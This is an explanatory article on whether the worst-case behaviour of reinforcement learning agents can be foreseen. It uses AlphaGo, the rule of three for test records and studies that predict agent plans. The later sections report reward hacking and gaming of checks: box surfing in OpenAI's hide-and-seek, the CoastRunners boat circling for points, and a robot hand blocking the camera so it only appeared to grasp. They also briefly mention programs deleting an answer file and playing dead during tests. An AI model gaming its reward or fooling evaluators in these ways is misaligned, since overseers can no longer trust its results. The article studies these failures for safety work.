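# Foreseeability of worst-case behaviour in reinforcement learning agents that discover novel strategies

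## What it means to foresee an agent's worst behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a board game or a driving simulator, and receives a number, called the reward, that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. Nobody has to show the agent what to do. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play backgammon, chess and Go at or above the level of the best humans.

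The same freedom creates a problem for the operator, meaning whoever trains, tests or deploys the agent and is responsible for it. Operators choose the reward and the environment but not the resulting behaviour, which is sometimes something none of them had thought of. Many of these surprises are harmless and a few are brilliant, but an operator also has to worry about the worst thing the agent will do and how much of that anyone can know beforehand.

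### Learning without examples

Tic-tac-toe is enough to show the parts. Suppose the agent plays crosses and keeps a table with one entry for every position. The entry is its current estimate of the chance of winning from there: 1 if there are three crosses in a row, 0 if the game is lost or drawn, and 0.5 everywhere else to begin with. On its turn the agent looks up the positions that its possible moves would produce and usually takes the one with the highest entry. Now and then it moves at random, because otherwise it would never try a move that it wrongly rates low. After each ordinary move it shifts the entry for the earlier position $s$ a little towards the entry for the later position $s'$:

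$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

In this example, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, a position rated 0.5 goes up to 0.55 when the agent has just won from it. Over many games, the higher ratings spread back from won positions to the moves that set them up. The agent's policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick a move in each position. In larger problems, a table would not fit in any computer, so a neural network replaces it and estimates ratings for new positions from similar ones it was trained on.

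The general aim, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write it, is a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

the expected total of the rewards $r_t$ over time, where the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The word "expected" matters a good deal below, since it means that training optimises an average.

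An agent learning to play crosses in noughts and crosses needs an opponent to play noughts. The opponent can be a person, or the agent can play both sides. Training an agent against copies or past versions of itself is called self-play. It uses no human games, so people contribute only the rules, the reward and the learning algorithm.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described an early success, a backgammon network that began with random weights. Its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it had learned the elementary tactics, and a later version, to which Tesauro added hand-made descriptions of the board, came within a point of a former world champion over 40 games. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", a bold play that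 leaves a piece exposed. TD-Gammon rated a quieter play higher, a few top players tried it and won, and slotting nearly disappeared from tournaments.

Go provides a cleaner comparison. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That older version, which played Move 37, had started from human games. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but was a much weaker player. Knowing what strong humans do is therefore a poor guide to what a strong self-taught program will do. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero's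 strategy may be "qualitatively different" from human play.

People disagree about how much human knowledge these programs do without. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection that such programs are hybrids, with prior human knowledge built in. They do not learn the rules or the idea of searching ahead through possible moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists what the makers of AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi, gave it: the rules, a network shaped to fit the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a cap on game length. Marcus seems right that these programs do not start from a blank slate. But nothing on that list would help an operator guess which strategies the program will settle on.

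Self-play can also go wrong in a way that its own results hide. Dice force a backgammon program into varied positions. In a game without chance, Tesauro warned, a program that trains against itself might explore only a narrow part of the game and develop "some horrible strategy" that works well enough against itself, and researchers had already seen such pathologies in checkers and Go. Part of the reason is that "beats" need not run in a straight line. In rock-paper-scissors each choice beats one rival and loses to another, and where a bigger game contains cycles like that, a policy can defeat every earlier version of itself and still lose badly to a stranger. (The amount that a perfectly chosen opponent could gain against a fixed policy is its exploitability.)

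### More situations than anyone can test

Testing a Go agent in every legal position to find its worst behaviour is infeasible because there are too many positions. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which makes $3^{361}$ arrangements. An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones of one colour touches at least one empty point. On a two-by-two board, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal. *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) gives the exact count for the full board, a 171-digit number equal to about $2.08 \times 10^{170}$, or 1.2% of all arrangements.

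Researchers computed the number of legal Go positions without listing them all. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) recount in *Combinatorics of Go* that programmers who tried listing them in 1994 published nothing larger than the four-by-five board. A five-by-five board would have taken about a week of computing, and a six-by-six board over 10,000 times longer, or around two centuries. The method that worked sweeps across the board and stores only the edge of the filled-in part, because two partly filled boards with the same edge have exactly the same legal completions. Even so, the final count took more than 250,000 processor-hours.

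In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero examined about $3 \times 10^{12}$ positions, fewer than one in $10^{157}$ of those that exist. This estimate assumes a generous 400 moves a game and includes the 1,600 simulations that the program ran before each move. If behaviour can depend on the earlier moves as well as the current position, there are even more cases to consider. Even a two-by-two board allows 386,356,909,593 different games.

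Almost all of these positions are junk that no sensible player would reach, and a network that handles one position well will usually handle its neighbours well too. Testing would be useless if this were not so. But an opponent looking for a weakness has no reason to stick to sensible positions, and an operator worried about the worst case wants assurance about every position. Tromp's count offers some hope, because it establishes a fact about every position without visiting each one. It could do so because legality has a simple structure, and the question of whether a trained network blunders somewhere is seldom that simple.

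### Average and worst case

Let $S$ be the set of situations that an agent may meet, $L(\pi, s)$ the loss (harm done, or failure at the task) when an agent with policy $\pi$ meets situation $s$, and $D$ the probability distribution from which the test situations come. Then

$$\text{average loss} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[L(\pi, s)], \qquad \text{worst-case loss} = \max_{s \in S} L(\pi, s).$$

Tests estimate the first. The second does not involve $D$ at all: a situation counts in full however rare it is.

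The average loss can limit how large the loss in a single situation could be. If losses are never negative, a situation's contribution to the average, $D(s)\,L(\pi, s)$, cannot exceed the average itself, so $L(\pi, s)$ is at most the average loss divided by $D(s)$. This limit is useful for a situation that makes up a tenth of the tests. For one that turns up once in a billion tests, an average loss of 0.001 is compatible with a loss of a million. For a situation that the tests cannot produce, $D(s)$ is zero and there is no limit. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes the general point that a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily badly on any given input, which is unacceptable where even one catastrophe is too many. Its formal setting is supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but the argument also applies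 to RL.

The problem may be even worse in reinforcement learning. Because training maximises expected reward, a policy that fails terribly once in ten million episodes loses almost none of it, and training does little to correct the failure. A huge penalty for the failure helps only if the agent fails this way during training, which at that rate may never happen.

An operator can instead search deliberately for situations in which the agent behaves badly. The worst behaviour found sets a lower limit on the worst case, because the agent can do at least that much damage. If the search finds nothing, the agent may be safe or the search may have been too weak, and the result alone does not show which. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that random testing is so inefficient at finding rare catastrophes that it can create a false sense of safety.

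### Four things an operator might have

"Foreseeing" an agent's worst behaviour can mean several things, and it is quite possible to have one of them and lack the rest.

The most demanding kind of foresight is predicting the act, the specific thing the agent will do in a specific situation. This is mostly infeasible with a strong agent, almost by definition, since anyone who could predict AlphaGo Zero's moves could play Go as well as it does. Running the program reveals the act, but only for one situation at a time.

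It is much easier to foresee a kind of failure than a specific one. Tesauro, for example, warned that self-play can produce a strategy that works against itself and nowhere else, and described the conditions that favour this. He did not specify the positions, the moves or how often the failure would occur. The warning is vague but useful, because a tester who takes it seriously will test the program against opponents it did not face in training.

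One can also foresee the rate of failures, meaning how often they occur and how severe they are. An insurer knows this about house fires without knowing which house will burn next. For many decisions, the rate matters most. One can estimate it by counting failures, without understanding the agent, though counting works only under certain conditions.

Finally, an operator may have a bound, a limit that holds whatever the agent does, as long as some stated assumptions are true. In TD-Gammon, the program generates the legal moves, the network scores the resulting positions, and the program plays the move with the highest score. If the move generator has no bugs, the program cannot make an illegal move, even if the network's weights are random. An operator can know this without predicting anything about the agent's play. But the bound does not cover the quality of that play, so TD-Gammon could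 still play terribly within the rules. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a more ambitious bound for agents whose sensor readings may be wrong. Its method assumes that the error stays within a stated range and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the worst error in that range. The guarantee does not hold for larger errors.

### What a clean test record is worth

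Of the four, the rate is the one that ordinary testing seems to deliver, so it is worth seeing how much a perfect record buys. Suppose an agent completes $N$ test episodes without a failure, and let $p$ be its true chance of failing in any one episode. The probability of so clean a record is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it one time in twenty solves

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $p \approx 3/N$, because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. This result is called the "rule of three". After $N$ trials with no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about $3/N$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for $N$ above 30 to fellow surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths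 or even no complications. They pointed out that a complication may still happen even if it has not happened yet.

A million clean episodes therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at three in a million. If the agent then runs a billion times, as popular software easily might, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures. Tests can easily mislead an operator on this scale. An agent that fails on average once in a million episodes has a 37% chance of completing a million test episodes without failing, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a billion. The operator would need three billion clean episodes to bring the upper limit down to one in a billion.

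The figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using the upper limit in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. It recommends stating prior beliefs openly and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculations. Drug regulators have met the same problem when using the rule for side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can make these effects look more common than they are.

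The rule also applies to subgroups, according to the same work. If only 300 of a million simulated drives were in heavy rain, the limit for heavy rain is one in 100, and the other 999,700 drives don't lower it unless one assumes that rain makes no difference.

This arithmetic assumes that an episode in deployment has the same chance of failure as an episode in the tests. For an RL agent, that assumption can be false in several ordinary ways. Further training produces a different policy, so strictly speaking the count of clean episodes restarts at zero. Users bring situations that the test designers left out. An opponent who has found one position in which the agent loses can steer back to it in every game, so a failure that random testing would meet once in a billion episodes now happens every time, even though the agent has not changed. Finally, $N$ trials "without a failure" means $N$ trials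 without a failure that the testers recognised. If they have not foreseen a kind of failure, they may well record it as a success.

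## AlphaGo: a win that was expected and moves that were not

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, and won four. Its developers had some reason to expect the win, but they did not expect the 37th move of the second game, and many of them could not explain it even after seeing it.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge but gives the opponent secure territory underneath. Players learn young that this exchange is acceptable on the third or fourth line and too generous on the fifth. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's makers, recalled in an interview that players were so shocked they suspected the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake. *AI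 Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints his recollection alongside a new account from Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office. The colleague explaining the game to the room was taken aback and briefly stopped talking. The staff then spent an hour or two discussing what the program's plan might be.

Google put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000, a figure calculated by AlphaGo's own network for predicting human moves. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine calculating probabilities, but that this move had changed his mind, and Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

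It is less clear whether the move won the game. Silver thought it did. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites experts who thought Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, though AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage late in the game. Later analysis with KataGo, a newer Go program, supports the move itself. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's preferred line was to make one other exchange first and then play the same move.

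### How the search reached an improbable move

AlphaGo learned from human games but could still play a move it rated as extremely unlikely for a human, because it uses separate networks to predict human moves and to evaluate positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Its policy network, trained on about 28 million positions from strong amateurs' games, gives each legal move a prior $P$, the probability that a human expert would choose it. Its value network, trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, estimates who will win from a given position.

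To choose a move, AlphaGo simulates thousands of continuations. At each position $s$ in a simulation, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of those tries, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each result mixes the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick game played to the end. The constant $c$ was 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that humans like, and it shrinks as the search tries them. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

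The prior delays an unusual move but does not forbid it. Suppose the favourite has a prior of one half and a $Q$ of 0.1 (a 55% chance of winning), and has taken nearly all the simulations. A rival with a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a $Q$ of 0, because it is untried, is first tried after about 50,000 simulations. If the result is 0.3, the rival now has the higher $Q$, and the search keeps returning to it while the good results continue. After another 50,000 or so simulations, it becomes the most-tried move. This example leaves out some refinements for parallel computing, but the scale is realistic, since the larger version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and a single processor thread could play about 1,000 quick games a second. Chris Maddison, a member of the team, likewise explained in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that human-like preferences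 guide the search at first, but better outcomes can overwhelm them.

AlphaGo therefore learned the low prior from human games and overruled it using judgement learned from self-play. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that, because self-play involves chance, a second AlphaGo trained by the same method on the same human games might never have explored positions of this sort or learned that the move was good. Knowing the training set-up may therefore not be enough to forecast such moves.

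### New openings and very large bets

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so it had no human prior to override. Silver describes how, over a 40-day training run, the program first rediscovered the *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that people have refined over many centuries, and then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that nobody knew. An observer who saw only the first half of the run would have concluded that human theory predicted the program's play rather well.

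Professionals began to copy the AlphaGo programs before they understood them. By October 2017 they were trying an early corner invasion that some versions of AlphaGo favoured, but Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that it had not brought them clearly consistent wins. Evidently they could copy the move without knowing how to follow it up.

Something similar happened in poker in 2017, when the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Human players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, and experts holding the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes wondering whether it was bluffing. Strong players had ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. Noam Brown, who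 helped build Libratus, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that the professionals lost even though the team gave them a log of all the program's hands at the end of each day, including those it had never had to show.

In each of these cases, anyone could have listed the surprising action in advance. A fifth-line shoulder hit is one of at most 361 places to put a stone, and the rules of no-limit poker explicitly allow a player to bet everything. The experts had considered these actions, at least as types, but had misjudged their value and dismissed them. That is a fairly mild failure of foresight, and it depends on the game having a short list of legal actions.

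### Predicting the win without the moves

People have long argued that surprises like these are unavoidable. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, met the problem in his fiction, because an author cannot write out the detailed thoughts of a much cleverer character. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in essays such as *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion, so a weaker player's predictions must fail in some positions.

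Yudkowsky's second point is that you can still predict the result. If the champion plays a beginner, you can be confident the champion will win, even if you have little idea how, because you know what the champion wants and how good they are at getting it.

The first half of this is sound, but it rules out only perfect prediction by a weaker player. Such a player could still foresee 95 of a champion's 100 moves. The whole difference in strength between the two would then have to come from the other five, because they play the same move wherever the prediction is right. Silver and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained networks to imitate experts, where small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength. Someone can therefore predict an agent's behaviour with high accuracy and still miss most of what makes the agent formidable.

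AlphaGo's win was less expected in 2016 than people tend to remember. Go professionals had studied its games against Fan Hui and, according to the University of Toronto article, gave it a 5 to 10% chance in each game against Lee. Even at 10%, and treating the games as independent, a program would win at least four games out of five in only about one match in 2,200. Lee himself expected an easy victory. The professionals' estimate was reasonable given the games they had seen, but those games were five months old and AlphaGo had kept training. DeepMind's internal tests gave the team some confidence, but Maddison says they did not know how strong the program had become relative to a player of Lee's calibre. In its own account, Google wrote that the 4–1 result surprised it too.

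Watching the games did not help outsiders much either. AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. An analysis published by the Future of Life Institute suggested that the board could therefore look balanced to professionals while Lee's chances slowly fell. Predicting that AlphaGo will win is a forecast about a rate, and such forecasts need recent measurements against comparable opponents.

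### Does it follow that advanced AI is unpredictable?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a stronger conclusion in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), where he argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than themselves, even if they know its goals. His proof has the same structure as Yudkowsky's argument. If a person could always predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. Yampolskiy counts this among the impossibility results of AI safety, but accepts that outcomes may be easier to predict than actions.

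This seems right for an unaided human mind, but an operator can run a copy of the program and see what it does. That is consistent with the proof, because a person with a copy of AlphaGo does play as well as AlphaGo, but it means the proof has little bearing on what operators can find out. Running a copy has its own limits. Each run covers only one situation, and two runs from the same position can end in different moves, because AlphaGo randomly rotates or reflects the board each time a network evaluates a position and its processors are not synchronized.

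Unpredictable moves also do not imply unpredictable harm. AlphaGo could only place a stone, pass or resign, so the worst possible outcome was a defeat for Lee or a public loss for DeepMind. People knew this before the match without predicting any moves, because the program's few available actions limited the harm it could do, whatever its intentions or skill. This protection weakens gradually as an agent's range of actions widens.

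The argument also shows only that a weaker player must miss some of a stronger player's good moves, not that it must miss the bad ones. In game four, Lee played a brilliant move 78, AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, and Lee won. AlphaGo had given Lee's move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as for its own move 37. A search that relies on such probabilities may spend few simulations on such an unlikely reply, which could explain the mistake, although Maddison cautioned that it was hard to tell which weakness had caused the loss. A weaker player could in principle foresee an error like this, and amateurs later learned to exploit a hidden weakness in much stronger Go programs.

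It therefore matters to an operator whether the feared behaviour is a blunder or a success. Vinge's argument applies fully to harm that an agent does by being good at something its makers did not want, but it is no reason to give up on predicting blunders.

### Reading an agent's plans

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how well a trained agent's actions can be predicted with access to its internals. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get a box permanently stuck. They trained four kinds of agent, then trained separate networks to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches ahead in a learned model of its environment, accuracy was 40% when the predictor saw only the current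 state and action. It rose to 87% when the predictor also saw the agent's plan, the continuation its search had visited most. If errors were independent, that would correspond to a rise from about 83% to 97% per action.

They also tested simulation on two agents that do not search explicitly, running each agent for five steps in a learned model of the puzzle and giving the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading MuZero's plans, as long as the model was accurate. When the researchers made the model worse, by shrinking it or adding randomness it could not represent, prediction accuracy generally fell further for simulation than for plan-reading. An agent in a faulty simulation meets states it has never seen and may behave in ways it never would in the real environment.

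One of their smaller results is the most worrying for safety. The researchers painted a random empty tile blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. For the two agents without explicit search, access to the agent's internal activations did not improve the predictions. The researchers suggest this is probably because the tile had no effect on the reward, so the agents did not represent it. If so, internal activations may also fail to help predict harms that the reward leaves out.

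In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside one of these agents, which has no explicit model of the puzzle. They trained very simple classifiers, with 160 parameters each, to predict from the agent's activations whether it would later step onto a given square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than classifiers given only the board. The decoded directions mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering these plans. Results for language-model agents are so far much weaker. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), activations taken just after the agent read the decisive fact predicted a later unauthorised action only slightly better than chance.

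These are all average scores on situations like those the predictor was trained on. An operator cannot tell from an 87% success rate whether the remaining 13% includes the behaviour they most need to know about.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A different response to Vinge's argument is to make the predictor stronger. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to extract chess ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people. They looked for directions in the network's internal activations that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it had searched but not chosen. They kept a direction only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if a weaker network trained on positions illustrating it could learn to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same type.

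Four top grandmasters then worked through the surviving ideas in three stages. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's answers to puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles built on the same ideas. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. The sample is very small, and practice may account for some of the gain. Still, a correct answer meant finding AlphaZero's move, so the same learning that made the grandmasters better players also made them better at predicting the program, much as Vinge's argument would suggest. The method has a drawback for an operator, though, because it excludes by design any idea the researchers could not teach.

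## Hide-and-seek: agents that exploited errors in the simulator

The rules of Go define every legal move, so the experts whom Move 37 astonished could have listed it as a possibility beforehand. A simulated physical world has no such list of moves, and agents in it can push, climb, grab and collide in combinations that its makers never tried. In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. For roughly the first 380 million episodes, the game developed as the team broadly expected.

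### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams, hiders and seekers, in an arena with randomly generated rooms and walls. The arena also contains boxes and ramps that agents can grab, drag and lock in place. The seekers cannot move at first, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange objects. Then the hiders receive +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area receives a penalty of 10. Agents receive no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

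The agents learned by self-play in a game where one team's gain was the other's loss, so each new trick gave the losing team something new to learn. The researchers counted six stages of strategy and counter-strategy.

| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run, seekers chase | Early in training | Ordinary movement |
| Hiders build shelters from locked boxes | About 25 million | Boxes and locking, as intended |
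| Seekers use ramps to climb into shelters | About 100 million | Ramps, as intended |
| Hiders lock the ramps out of reach | About 110 million | Locking, as intended |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelter | About 380 million | A flaw in how agents move |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still | Locking, as intended |

According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the forts, but not that seekers would ride on boxes. Baker and colleagues write that they "originally believed" the fourth stage would be the last. That belief was reasonable, because a seeker without a ramp seemed to have no way over a wall.

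The seekers found one, which the team named "box surfing". A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves, and the box slides to the hiders' shelter with the seeker on top. A person could not move a real crate this way, but an agent in this simulator moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground.

The fifth stage began about 270 million episodes after the fourth. Someone who stopped the experiment after 300 million episodes would have seen the designers' forecast come true and then hold for longer than it took to come true. A seeker may well have surfed by accident in that time, but surfing had not become an established strategy. The rule of three does not apply here, because the policies were still changing.

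A trial run using less compute would have been even more misleading. According to OpenAI's announcement, the number of stages depended on the batch size, the amount of experience used in each policy update. With the two smallest batch sizes mentioned, the agents never reached even the fourth stage in their allotted episodes. According to an appendix to the paper, the stages also depended on how much the researchers randomised the arena.

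### Which surprises came from faults

Five of the six strategies used the objects as the designers had intended. The designers did not reward the seekers for climbing ramps, but they had put ramps in the arena, and ramps have few other uses. Only surfing relied on a fault, which was in the team's rule for moving agents rather than in the underlying physics engine.

Two other exploits fall outside the six stages. Dharna and colleagues recount that the earliest version of the arena had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a piece of wall, then ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the outer wall and out of the game. Unlike the first exploit, this one relied on a flaw in the physics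 engine, which handled contact between solid objects imperfectly.

Baker and colleagues also failed to foresee a strategy that required no error in the simulator's physics. In a variant where there was food to protect, they expected the agents to build forts around it. Instead, the hiders used boxes to trap the seekers, which the researchers called "completely surprising".

In principle, someone could have found surfing by reading the code, which contained both the rule that lets an agent push itself along in mid-air and the rule for grabbing. But surfing combines standing on a box, grabbing it and moving without a foothold. A simulator with 20 such mechanics has 190 pairs of them and 1,140 triples, nearly all of them harmless, and a reader would have to examine the right triple and ask what an agent could do with it.

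### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an earlier surprise of a different kind, involving an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

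Nothing was wrong with the simulator here. The boat obeyed the rules of the game, and the fault lay in what the researchers had chosen to reward. DeepMind (2020) explains the circling as a case of reward shaping, the practice of paying an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". To shape a reward in this safer way, the designer gives every state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered so far, and pays the agent $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the payments over an endless run add up to

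$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because the first part of each payment cancels the second part of the next. The total depends only on where the agent starts. It is the same for every policy, so it cannot make circling more attractive than racing. A target that reappears breaks this pattern by paying out again on every lap.

This alone would not have fixed the problem in CoastRunners. The game's score did not directly reward progress round the course, and potential-based rewards alone would have left every policy equally good, so the researchers would also have needed a reward for finishing.

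OpenAI suggested several other remedies, including having people judge the agent's behaviour, and warned that these might also have shortcomings. A 2017 experiment, which Dharna and colleagues retell, soon showed a problem with human judgement. People watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it.

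### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Both of OpenAI's cases are reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Dharna and colleagues sort such cases by whether the flaw is in the reward or the environment. When the reward is flawed, as in CoastRunners, the agent acts within the environment's intended rules but collects points for the wrong thing. Hide-and-seek is an example of a flawed environment, where the reward may be reasonable but the agent gets it through a glitch or a missing constraint.

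They admit that the distinction between a flawed environment and a flawed reward is fuzzy, as one of their StarCraft examples shows. Researchers were training agents to control small armies in this strategy game. The agents learned to leave the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought rather well. The researchers changed the area's boundary, so the case counts as a flawed environment. If they had penalized the agents for leaving, it would have counted as a flawed reward. The classification therefore depends partly on which fix the researchers chose.

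The distinction is still useful to an operator who plans to use the agent outside the simulator. Box surfing would not work with real boxes, so the agent would probably just have learned something useless. A real boat with the CoastRunners reward would keep circling. But a real environment can also lack a needed constraint. When DeepMind researchers trained a controller for the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor, it stabilised the hot gas with coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the researchers not to do it again.

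### The case for learning from old surprises

Researchers have collected many of these stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 of them about simulated evolution, in which programs improve by random variation and selection instead of RL. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind keeps a public list that covers RL as well. She also helped compile Dharna and colleagues' August 2026 collection of 26 accounts, 16 of them new.

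The 2018 collection appeared about 18 months before the hide-and-seek paper, so it allows a rough test of whether the agents' exploits were foreseeable. In one of its stories, virtual creatures that Karl Sims bred in the 1990s found that knocking two of their body parts together in a certain way triggered an error that threw them into the air. In another, simulated robots in a video game were supposed to learn to walk around walls, but evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls instead. A reader of these stories could reasonably have predicted that agents in a new physics simulator would find some impossible way of moving and use it to get past an obstacle. The reader could not have predicted the details from the stories, such as the box, the locked ramp or the 380 million episodes.

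Reward flaws recur in a similar way. The CoastRunners agent repeatedly collected points from a source that renewed itself. In another StarCraft experiment, the researchers rewarded damage to enemy shields, and the agents let the shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels killing monsters. An agent playing Pokémon, rewarded for seeing new screens, stayed in the first town watching the animated flowers and water. The later cases occurred even though this kind of failure was already well known and had a famous example.

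Occasionally an earlier case closely resembles the new behaviour. In 2024 a team led by Sumeet Batra was searching for different ways a simulated humanoid could walk, and assumed that it could not move without foot contact. The humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips. Nine years earlier, a six-legged robot had flipped onto its back and moved without using its feet, and Lehman and colleagues had included that case in their collection.

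This is decent evidence that the kind of behaviour was foreseeable in hide-and-seek and CoastRunners, even though the specific act was not. Dharna and colleagues go further, writing that most experienced developers now expect most reward functions to contain loopholes. That expectation is probably right, but it is too general to help anyone find the loopholes. It is much more useful to predict that an agent will repeatedly collect any reward that replenishes, because an operator can check for such rewards.

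### What is wrong with the evidence

These matches are easy to draw once one knows the outcome. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was. A list of 32 varied stories will also resemble almost any surprise in some respect. The same list includes programs that deleted the answer file and organisms that played dead during tests, so someone using it to forecast hide-and-seek might have worried about those behaviours instead. A fair test would have people write down their predictions before training and then count misses and false alarms, as researchers have since begun to do for language models.

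The anecdotes were also selected because they make good stories. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. The call for the 2026 collection asked for cases in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". People don't submit training runs in which the agent behaved as expected. Without knowing how many such runs there were, we cannot calculate a rate from 26 accounts, which would look much the same whether one run in ten went wrong or one in a hundred thousand. Dharna and colleagues may be right to conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, but anecdotes gathered in this way cannot show it.

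Collections of exploits are also biased in the other direction, because they can only include exploits that somebody noticed. In the StarCraft case with the built-in program, rewards were rising and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they watched the agents play. If an exploit looks like a success on every check the researchers make, they will publish it as one.

### Using a list before training

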